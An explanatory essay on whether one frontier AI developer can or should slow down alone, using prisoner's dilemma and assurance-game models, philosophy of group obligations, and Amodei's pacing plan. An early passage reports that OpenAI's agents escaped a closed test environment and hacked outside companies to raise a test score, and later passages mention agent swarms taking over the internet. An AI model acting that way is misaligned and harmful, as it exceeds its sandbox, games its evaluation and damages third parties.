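# What a single AI developer ought to do when the outcome depends on many

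## Why advice to "AI labs" may not tell one lab what to do

A frontier developer, often called an "AI lab," is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A few American companies lead the field in late 2026, with Chinese developers behind them. Most of the advice these developers get from politicians, campaigners and their own staff addresses them as a group, urging them to slow down or agree on common limits. This advice runs into an old problem in moral philosophy and in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A course of action can be best for a group even when no member has a good reason to start on it alone.

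At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer slower progress, but insisted that they could not slow down alone. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis answered "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Amodei pointed to the difficulty of getting "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down."

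In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a mood in the industry afterwards that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no single lab could risk slowing down alone.

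Then, on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay in favor of "pacing," which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping. The essay laid out a three-step plan, one step of which Anthropic took on by itself. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Hassabis, who head the three other biggest labs, endorsed it the same day. Berkowitz (2026) gives an hour-by-hour account in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. All four now agreed that progress should slow, but none of them had learned from this how fast his own lab should train its next model.

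### What "cannot" means here

Nothing physically prevents a lab from training its models more slowly. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press article published in the Los Angeles Times, noted that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down at any time. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Anthropic later postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

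"We cannot slow alone" combines two claims that people rarely separate. One is that slowing alone would lose the company many customers and investors and much of its influence. The other is that it would do the world little good, because competitors would carry on. Either claim can be true without the other, and both depend on the lab. A small lab might ruin itself by stopping and change nothing. A lab far in front might slow a little, lose hardly anything, and take some pressure off the labs behind it. The company's losses matter most to its shareholders. Someone who cares only about the world's safety can set much of those losses aside, but still has to ask whether the sacrifice would achieve anything.

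### The companies, their employees and the governments

AI companies do not all want the same thing. In July, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the calls for a slowdown, arguing, according to Semafor, that "superintelligence," AI far more capable than people, should not be "restricted to a few institutions." Reassurance about what rivals will do might help a lab that wants everyone to slow down but fears being the only one to do it, but it is of no use to a company that does not want a slowdown.

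Employees are a second group of actors, and they often disagree with what their employer does. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him alongside Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race. More than a thousand others had stayed in their jobs and signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow the whole field.

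Governments decide much of what the companies can do together. Competition law limits the agreements that rivals may make, which is why Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support. But governments are also racing each other. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," said Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, in September. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Still, the Trump administration published a voluntary accord on AI safety practices on September 29. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). By early December the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety before the end of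 the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The risk depends on all of these actors because the harm from a badly controlled model is not limited to the company that trained it. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. If that happened, even the most careful lab would suffer the damage along with everyone else.

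Each lab's speed also affects the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei conceded that a company at the front accelerates the field, but argued that it can also spread responsible practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he wrote that those companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, a lab's caution affects more than its own models. But this is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and it does not show how large the effect is.

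### A leaking roof, two grocers and an early run

A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group would gain from some result, but each member can leave the work of achieving it to the others. For example, a building with ten apartments has a leaking roof. The repair costs $10,000, and a dry building is worth $2,000 to each owner, or $20,000 to all ten. Together they should fix the roof, but no owner will spend $10,000 alone to gain $2,000. They could each pay $1,000, but any owner may hope that the other nine will cover the missing share.

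The roof example leaves out rivalry, which matters a great deal to AI companies. An owner who refuses to pay takes nothing from the owners who do, but a lab that keeps going while another slows may take the slower lab's customers, staff and position at the frontier.

The prisoner's dilemma captures this. Two grocers on one street both close on Sundays. Their customers buy the same amount each week whether the shops open for six days or seven, so Sunday trading would bring no new business to the street. But if one grocer opens on Sunday, he takes some of the other's trade. He therefore does better by opening if his rival stays closed. He also does better by opening if his rival opens, since otherwise he loses customers himself. The rival reasons in the same way. Both end up working on Sundays for the money they made before. What makes this a prisoner's dilemma is that one choice is better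 for each side *whatever the other does*, and yet both would be better off if neither made it. (The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom can shorten his own sentence by confessing, and who serve longer if both confess than if both keep quiet.)

An assurance game looks similar from outside. Two friends plan to run together at dawn. Each would rather run with the other than stay in bed, but would rather stay in bed than show up alone. Each will come if she is sure the other will, but if she doubts it she stays home, and both may miss a run they wanted.

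For example, suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race, and each ranks the four possible outcomes. The values below are invented, and higher is better.

| Outcome for one lab | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both slow | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. Let *p* be the probability one lab assigns to its rival slowing. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Racing is worth 1 more at every value of *p*, so even a lab that is certain its rival will slow has no reason of its own to slow.

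In the assurance game, if the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 1 + 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. If slowing while the rival races would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, the lab should slow only when *p* is above seven eighths. A lab can therefore sincerely want a joint slowdown and still race because it is only 80 percent sure that its rival will slow.

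The remedies also differ. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes what racing is worth to them, such as a law, a penalty or a contract that a court will enforce. Labs in an assurance game may need only good information about one another. Amodei's plan has elements of both. He wants outside evaluators inside each company so that others can check what it does, and he wants government-backed limits.

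### Which game are the labs in?

The executives' public remarks do not settle whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios and Transformer both called it. Hassabis's "I think so" shows that he prefers a pause by everyone to a race by everyone, but that preference appears in both columns of the table. The two games differ in whether a lab would keep to a slow pace once its rivals had slowed, when it could profit from speeding up.

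Some evidence suggests that AI developers face an assurance game. According to SmarterX, Amodei said at Davos that if American companies stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out." OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, describes a problem of missing information, in which a company has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals hold to comparable standards.

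But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would talk in the same way. It gives up nothing by saying "we will slow if they do," and saying so may persuade a rival to slow first. The record of commercial rivals is not encouraging. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Its counterexample is the Asilomar conference of 1975, which did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks. But the rivals at Asilomar were scientists, and they were not preparing to list their laboratories on the stock market.

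David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier voluntarily, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning rules that companies shape to suit themselves. This is too harsh as a test of one lab acting alone, since even a sincere lab in an assurance game races when it doubts that others will hold back. The test is fairer to two labs whose chiefs have agreed in public, because each then has more reason to expect the other to act.

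The labs may well be in different games with different rivals. Assurance is plausible among a few American companies whose leaders know each other and say similar things. It is much less so between American and Chinese developers, where neither side can easily check the other. The model is also simpler than reality, in which there are more than two labs, they choose repeatedly, and they can slow by degrees.

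### What is best for all, what one should do, and who is to blame

People who argue about slowing AI often mix up three questions: what would be best if everyone did it, what one actor should do given what the others will probably do, and who is to blame once something has gone wrong. The answers can differ, as they do for the owners of the leaking building. It would be best if all ten paid, but an owner who knows that nobody else will pay gains nothing by paying $1,000 alone. If the ceiling then falls and breaks a visitor's arm, the visitor may reasonably blame all ten.

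Bessent's remark about China concerns what the United States should do as things are, and gives no reason to think that a pause by both countries would be bad. Hassabis said at Davos what he would favor if everyone joined, but his answer doesn't settle what Google DeepMind should do when others have not.

Amodei's November essay mixes objections that depend on what others do with objections that don't. He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. The first reason loses its force if those states pause too, but the other two would still stand. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, made this complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable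 if it included all relevant parties and, if not, to rest his case on the remaining objections. The request is fair, because until a speaker answers it, listeners cannot tell whether better coordination would change his mind.

Blame follows different rules from advice. Amodei wants AI companies to answer in court for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility apportioned by fault. Under such a rule, a careless company would owe damages even if a competitor would have done the same thing a month later, while a careful company might owe nothing for an accident its own model caused. The prospect of paying damages can change how a company behaves beforehand, but a verdict on last year's conduct does not determine how fast a lab should train next year. Advice has to address that question, and it depends on both what would be best for everyone and what one actor should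 do now.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, September 2026), lawmakers called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. They may be right that this would be best, but no lab can do this alone, because an agreement needs at least two parties. One lab can still publish the terms it would accept, name the rivals that would have to join, and let outsiders in to check its conduct. A researcher at that lab has less power, but she can ask her managers whether such terms exist and decide what to do if they don't. Readers can work out what most advice to "the labs" means for one developer or researcher by asking who could carry it out and what the others are likely to do.

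## Sorting recommendations by who can carry them out

Recommendations to AI labs can sound alike but differ in whether one lab can carry them out alone. Any lab could let outside experts test its models next month, whatever its rivals did, but agreeing on a speed limit for training requires at least one other lab. Four steps are enough to tell the two kinds of recommendation apart.

1. Name the addressee, meaning the company, person or government that should act.
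2. List what that addressee can do by itself.
3. Ask whether doing it would still be right if the others did not join in.
4. If it would not, say how many others must join, and what the addressee can do to bring that about.

Advice is *individually actionable* if one actor can carry it out and has good reason to, whatever the others do. Outside testing is an example. Advice is *conditionally actionable* if one actor can carry it out but has good reason to only when enough others do the same. For example, a lab might keep its training slow only if enough other labs do too. Advice is *collectively actionable* if several actors could carry it out together but none could do so alone, as with any agreement.

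People who give advice often skip step 4, perhaps because it takes the most work. The number of developers who must join depends on what they are joining. Suppose two labs are level at the front and everyone else is at least nine months behind. If the two leaders stop for three months, they will still be at least six months ahead, so nobody else needs to join. If they stop for two years, the others will pass them unless nearly everybody stops too. In September 2026 Alberto judged that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress at the frontier and that the others would find it hard to catch up. If so, a short slowdown needs far fewer participants than the whole industry.

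### Two labs and what is good for the world

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game measure what each lab gains for itself. Step 3 is about the whole world, so one number per outcome is enough here. The numbers are invented, and higher is better for everyone.

| Value to the world | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 10 | 1 |
| Lab A races | 1 | 4 |

The best outcome is for both labs to slow down. If only one slows down, the result is worse than a race, assuming that lab loses its influence over how the field develops while the other carries on with less competition and no more care. So if Lab B is going to race, the world is better off if Lab A races too (4 against 1).

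Lab A usually won't know what Lab B will do. Let *p* be the chance that B slows. If A slows, the expected value is 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. If A races, it is 1*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. Slowing is better when *p* is above 1 in 4. Lab A should therefore slow even if it thinks B will probably race, for example if it gives B a 30 percent chance of slowing.

A lab that worries about its own losses needs much more reassurance than that. The difference arises because someone who cares about the world also has to count the bad outcome that results when the lab races while its rival slows. For that person, if a one-sided slowdown were a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 1, the threshold would rise only to about 41 percent, and it would never pass one half however bad the one-sided outcome was.

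The argument is most sensitive to the value assigned to slowing alone. Someone who thinks any delay by any lab helps might put it at 5. Then slowing beats racing whatever B does (10 against 5 if B slows, 5 against 4 if B races), and one lab can act on "slow down" by itself. Campaigners who tell one company to stop and executives who say stopping would be useless disagree largely about this number.

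The table also treats the two labs as interchangeable, and they may not be. Suppose A is careful and B is careless, so that the world gets 1 if only A slows but 6 if only B does. A should now slow only if *p* is above 3 in 7, or about 43 percent. B should slow whatever A does, so the same advice is conditional for A but not for B. The people who run a lab, however, tend to think that theirs is the careful one. Amodei wrote in November that he founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make AI less risky overall than if the company did not exist. If both labs believe they are the careful one, both will apply the careful lab's higher threshold, so an outsider should ask each for evidence that it is careful.

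### "We ought to" and "I ought to"

The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a table of this shape in 1965, and Donald Regan later built a theory of cooperation around such tables. *What We Together Ought to Do* (Dietz 2016) gives an example. Two industrialists each hold a stock of a chemical that would reverse global warming if both released it. If only one did, the damage would be far worse than the warming. Together they ought to release it, but an industrialist who knows the other will refuse ought not to release his.

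David Estlund's 2020 case of two surgeons makes the same point more simply. A patient will die painlessly without a simple operation, for which Dr. Slice must cut and Dr. Patch must stitch. If only one of them does her part, the patient dies in agony. Each knows that the other is going to play golf. Mellor and Shea, in *What Are We to Do?*, explain why "Slice and Patch ought to operate" is true while "Slice ought to cut" is false. We judge what the surgeons should do together by comparing the results of what they could do together, and operating has the best result. We judge what Slice should do by comparing the results of her own choices, and cutting has the worst result because Patch will be playing golf.

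It would be odd to put the outcome down to bad luck alone. Frank Jackson, whose essay *Group morality* (1987) started much of this discussion, insisted that in such cases "something wrong is done," unlike in a flood. But he tied the individual's duty to the group's conduct. In the version Dietz discusses, if we together ought to do something, and we *will* do it if I do my part, then I ought to do my part. Slice's case doesn't meet the second condition because Patch won't be there.

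Dietz thinks that even this goes too far. Suppose two people are about to rescue two strangers when one of them learns that her own child is in danger and that she can't help with both rescues. The pair may have most reason to save the strangers, but she ought to go to her child. So the others' cooperation gives each member of a group *a* reason to do her part, but other duties can outweigh it. A government that joins a worldwide slowdown could likewise owe its own citizens something it doesn't owe everyone else.

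Dietz also reports Derek Parfit's remark that if both people would do the better thing as soon as one of them suggested it, then each acts wrongly by not suggesting it. This supports step 4. Slice may be right not to cut, but if there is any chance that Patch would come back from the golf course, Slice ought to phone her.

It can also happen that each member of a group ought to do something that they ought not all to do. Mellor and Shea describe a grandmother with dementia who enjoys a visit from one grandchild but becomes upset if two come on the same day. Each grandchild knows that the other isn't going, so each ought to go, but they ought not both to go. Advice to "every lab" can fail in the same way. If each lab saw that no other lab was sending software flaws to the same three volunteers, and so sent them every flaw its own models found, the labs together would overwhelm the volunteers.

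The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a related dispute about one person at two different times. Professor Procrastinate can agree to review a student's paper and then review it, which would be best. But if he agrees, he will never review it, and the student will end up worse off than if he had declined and she had asked someone else. Possibilists think he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing he could do. Actualists think he ought to decline, because he would not review the paper if he agreed.

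Jackson and Pargetter defended the actualist answer in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). This answer seems to give the professor two duties that he can't fulfill together: to say no, and to say yes and then write the review. They reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he has a duty to say no only because he would not write the review. If he said yes and wrote it, that duty would disappear, and he would have done everything he ought. Similarly, each of the two labs ought to race, given that the other will, and together they ought to slow. If they slowed together, neither would have failed in any duty by not racing.

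The two cases differ in the excuse. Procrastinate declines because of his own laziness, which he can control, and possibilists have a point when they refuse to let him use it. Slice declines because Patch would go golfing, which she can't control. So a lab that refuses to slow down because its rival would carry on has a better excuse than a lab that refuses because its own board would lose patience after a month.

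Some philosophers object to saying what "we" ought to do unless "we" are organized. A duty needs someone who is able to carry it out, and a crowd with no way of making decisions can't try to do anything. On this view, "the AI industry ought to slow down" fails to name anyone who could have the duty, because the industry has no meeting that could vote on it and no officer who could order it. A single company, by contrast, has goals, a procedure for assigning tasks, and staff who treat those tasks as binding. *Collectives’ and Individuals’ Obligations* even argues that such organized groups can bear the same kinds of obligation as individual people.

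Mellor and Shea disagree about the crowd. They think two people can have a duty together without forming an organization, just as two people can dance a tango together if each intends her half. This dispute is hard to settle, but it has limited practical effect because neither side thinks Slice should cut. The critics of group duties also offer a useful suggestion for step 4. If nobody can receive the advice, an individual lab can help set up a body that could.

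### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay is easier to sort than most advice because he names who should take each step. The first is to give outsiders lasting, employee-like access to a company. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei suggests the research group METR for the job and points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff.

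A developer can invite outside evaluators without asking its rivals, and if the evaluators catch a dangerous mistake in its training, the world is safer whatever other companies do. The harm from showing outsiders trade secrets would have to be very large to outweigh this benefit. Anthropic committed to this step "unilaterally," and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India reported. But thezvi finds that neither company has given its evaluators the full access it promised.

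Evaluators also help with step 4. Amodei calls them the key to making any promise about pacing verifiable. In the two-lab table, B should slow only if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that A will. If B puts the chance at 15 percent, and credible reports from inside A raise that estimate to 35 percent, slowing becomes the right choice for B. So one company acting alone can make conditional advice easier for another to follow.

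The plan's next step, democratic coordination, asks frontier companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards and to limit the pace of unchecked AI advances. This advice is collectively actionable, because one lab can write a standard and obey it, but the standard isn't common until others adopt it. Amodei thinks the companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while they wait for legislation. Limits on pace are harder. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a deal could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output, which raises problems under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It also warns that existing exemptions protect companies only partly.

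Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Hanley and Rao (2026) don't believe the companies need one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without waiting for new leadership in Washington. Whether the government or the companies should act next depends on whether the companies need a waiver.

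If the labs agreed on a limit, staying under it would be conditionally actionable, meaning that each lab could do it provided the others complied.

Amodei addresses the last step, global coordination, to governments rather than developers, asking the United States and other democracies to attempt it with authoritarian governments. One government can offer talks, but it needs another's agreement to conclude a treaty. Alberto recounts that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." By November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

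The Indian Express lists the agreements that Amodei would start with, such as testing powerful models before release and banning AI help with biological weapons. A more ambitious agreement would set a shared "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The United States and China each have reason to keep their AI from helping to make a plague whatever the other does, so an agreement would mostly add verification to something both should do anyway. The speed limit depends on an agreement, at least in Amodei's view, because he thinks American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese labs are free to advance. This difference seems a good reason to begin with the narrower agreements.

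### Pause, publish, protect, regulate

Four other recommendations come up again and again, and they fall into different places.

A developer can pause its own training, but a worldwide pause takes collective action. Whether one developer should pause while others continue depends on what a lone pause is worth, so an adviser who tells one company to pause has to defend a number like the 5 above or say who else must join. Amodei promised, without mentioning rivals, that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop." This promise is in tension with his wish to stay ahead of authoritarian states, which would still be racing after Anthropic stopped. It makes sense if he thinks a company should not build something it believes to be unsafe even when others will. thezvi raises a more practical doubt, seeing no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice the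 problem in time.

A company can publish safety research without waiting for other companies to do the same. Rivals can use a published method whether or not they publish anything themselves, and if even one adopts it, that rival's models become safer. The company still has to check that each paper would not help attackers or speed up capabilities development, but that depends on the paper's contents, not on whether other companies also publish. A researcher at the company may not be able to act alone, since she often needs her employer's permission.

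Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model. A lab can protect its own weights whatever other labs do, and this can reduce the overall risk of theft even if a thief could target another lab instead. Suppose two labs have equally capable models, and each has a 20 percent risk of theft in a year, independent of the other. The chance that a thief gets at least one model is 36 percent. If one lab cuts its own risk to 5 percent, the chance falls to 24 percent, and if both do, it falls to about 10 percent. One lab acting alone therefore achieves nearly half of what the two could achieve together, so the recommendation is individually actionable. The benefit would be smaller if a determined thief moved on to the weaker target.

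One company can support a bill alone, even though only a legislature can pass it and even if the company would lose too much by slowing down by itself. In a September passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei argued that regulation is the most effective way to pace the field because it covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate. The article objects that heavy rules would burden newcomers more than established companies like Anthropic. That risk is a reason to look closely at each bill, and to make any recommendation to support regulation name a specific one. A company that favors "regulation" in general has not yet committed to anything, whereas Amodei's November essay at least lists what a law should contain, including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement.

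### Two ways to get the sorting wrong

A common mistake is to leave the addressee vague. Reece (2026) quotes the lab employees' July statement that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time." The statement does address an appeal to the US government, but this sentence alone lets an engineer, a senator and a voter each think it means somebody else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the issue of who should act under Amodei's plan by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Two people can agree that "we must pace the frontier" when one means the companies and the other means Congress.

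The other mistake is to say "we cannot do it alone" about something a developer could do alone. Slowing down involves several separate actions, and only some of them require other developers to act too. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. Any company can hold back its own release. This would help against criminals who want to misuse a model, but it would do much less about Amodei's worry over self-improvement, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

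The same confusion arises with antitrust law. The risk that Holland & Knight describes comes from competitors *agreeing* to slow down. A lab can decide by itself to spend two more months on testing without making an agreement with anyone, so it can't cite the missing waiver as a reason not to. It may still have a good reason, such as a belief that its rivals would overtake it in that time and be less careful once ahead. But that is a claim about the effects of the delay, and the lab should have to argue for it.

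## Estimating the difference one developer makes

Judging whether one lab's delay would help or harm requires knowing how the outcome depends on what each developer does. The two-lab table specified this by giving each outcome a value, but the dependence differs from one harm to another.

### Harms that add up, thresholds and weakest links

Some harms add up, so every developer who contributes less reduces the total. The philosopher Jonathan Glover illustrated this in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover 2003). A hundred hungry bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they return, feeling guilty, and each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go without lunch. Glover holds that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable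 harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

Fake sexual images of real people follow this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses them as an example of harm to third parties, which companies have too little reason to prevent. A lab whose image generator refuses to make such images spares some victims, unless users get them from another tool.

The risk of losing control over AI may also add up across developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Each lab's models add to the monthly chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. If every lab goes at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 75 percent, an illustrative figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.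 If one lab almost stopped and the other two carried on as before, the chance would be about 61 percent by Gan's formula.

Other outcomes have a threshold. One vote changes an election only if the candidates would otherwise tie or finish one vote apart. A slowdown may work similarly. It gives the people who defend hospitals and power grids more time only if enough of the leading labs join, because otherwise the rest would release the same capabilities on the old schedule.

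Sometimes the least careful developer determines the outcome. For example, if a thief can choose among several equally capable models and steal the weights of the worst-guarded one, better security on the others doesn't help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the danger of AI in a similar way, as depending only on how far the most advanced firm has gotten ahead of safety work. If two firms are level and one pauses, the danger grows just as fast, because the other keeps going.

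So the same restraint by one of three equally capable labs could cut the risk from 75 to 61 percent if the labs' risks add up, or leave it unchanged if the leading lab sets the total risk. Adding the risks seems more accurate while several labs run models of similar strength, because each model can go wrong independently. The leading lab matters more if the danger appears only at some new level of capability.

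### When one actor is enough

Some actions take effect even if only one developer takes them. If five labs each discover a dangerous technique and one publishes it, the other four cannot keep it secret by staying silent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that people will take such actions too often even if everyone means well.

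In one model, each agent estimates how good an act would be for the world and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the act is harmful by one standard deviation of the errors, one agent alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with five it is about 58 percent. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and that agent has usually made the largest error. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, introduced a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, although many others could have done so. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

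The remedy is to require a higher estimate of an act's value before taking it when others could have acted and have not. An agent's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it, and their decisions are evidence against acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high the estimate should be when good and bad acts are equally common and the value of acts varies as much as the errors in estimating it. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only on an estimate above 1. Agents can also pool their reasoning or defer to the group, following what the paper calls a principle of conformity.

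*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support this principle. That is a fair point against deferring to the majority as a general habit. It has less force when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can take them back, and the unilateralist's curse is more serious for irreversible acts.

The curse also works in reverse when an undertaking needs everyone's agreement. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others think would do good. If a pacing agreement needed every leading lab, the lab most pessimistic about it could block it. A lab that slows its own training neither releases anything nor blocks anyone else. The curse therefore gives a lab reason to hesitate before publishing what others hold back or refusing an agreement that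 others accept, but little reason to hesitate before slowing down.

### A threshold with five developers

Suppose there are five developers, and the risk falls only if at least four of them slow down. One developer is decisive, meaning that its choice changes the outcome, if exactly three of the other four slow down. If fewer do, the total can't reach four even with its help, and if all four do, the total is already enough. If each of the others slows down independently with probability *p*, the chance that exactly three do is 4*p*³(1 − *p*), because any one of the four could be the one that doesn't.

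Now let the fall in risk be worth 100 and let slowing cost 5, in the same units.

| Chance that each other developer slows | Chance of being decisive | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0036 | −4.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.076 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 0.039 | −1.1 |

Slowing is worthwhile when *p* is between about 26 percent and just under 99 percent. At 10 percent the developer would almost certainly lose 5 and change nothing. At 99 percent the other four will almost certainly succeed without it, so it has a reason to leave the slowing to them, like the owner who hopes the neighbors will pay for the roof.

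The formula assumes that the others choose independently, but they probably don't, because they read the same news and answer to the same governments. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a serious AI accident, after which each lab independently slows with probability 0.5, and that without an accident no lab slows. Before anyone knows whether an accident will happen, each lab's chance of slowing is 0.1, as in the top row of the table. But the chance of being decisive is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percent, which is fourteen times as high as in that row, and slowing breaks even. A lab that can wait should slow only after an accident, when slowing is worth 20. Correlation can also lower the chance of being decisive. If the other four labs always do the same thing, there will never be exactly three that slow, so the fifth can never be decisive.

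A developer's own choice may also influence the others. The difference it makes is then the probability that at least three others slow if it slows, minus the probability that all four slow if it races. If its example raises each of the others' probability of slowing from 0.1 to 0.3, the difference is about 8 percentage points, so slowing has an expected benefit of 8.4 against a cost of 5. Slowing can also make the others less likely to slow. If each would slow with probability 0.5 while it races, but only 0.3 once it slows and leaves them an opening, the expected benefit is about 2, compared with 25 if their probability stayed at 0.5.

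*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence on influence from a laboratory game in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave like this, a leader that slows down both sets an example and reduces the pressure on those behind it. But the heads of AI companies, unlike the participants, answer to investors, so they may behave differently.

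### Does a small chance of a large effect settle it?

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that someone who cares about consequences needs only calculations of this kind. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases of a chicken have no effect on the butcher's orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for another crate, and nobody knows which one. Each purchase therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. Its expected effect is one more chicken suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a single chicken after every sale.

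If *n* people act and one of the acts, nobody knows which, triggers a total harm *B*, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n*. If the acts together do good worth *g*, each does *g*/*n* of it. So whenever *B* is greater than *g*, each act's expected harm is greater than the good it does, and everyone has reason to refrain however large *n* is.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies with the example of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, one customer in 5,000 triggers 5,000 extra shirts, so buying a shirt should cause one more shirt on average. But sales have never come near 18,001, so the expected effect of one purchase is almost zero. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have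 similar slack at every stage. The expected effect of one act depends on how far the total is from the tipping point and how reliably anyone can know this. One vote, for example, has almost no expected effect in an election where a candidate has a dependable lead.

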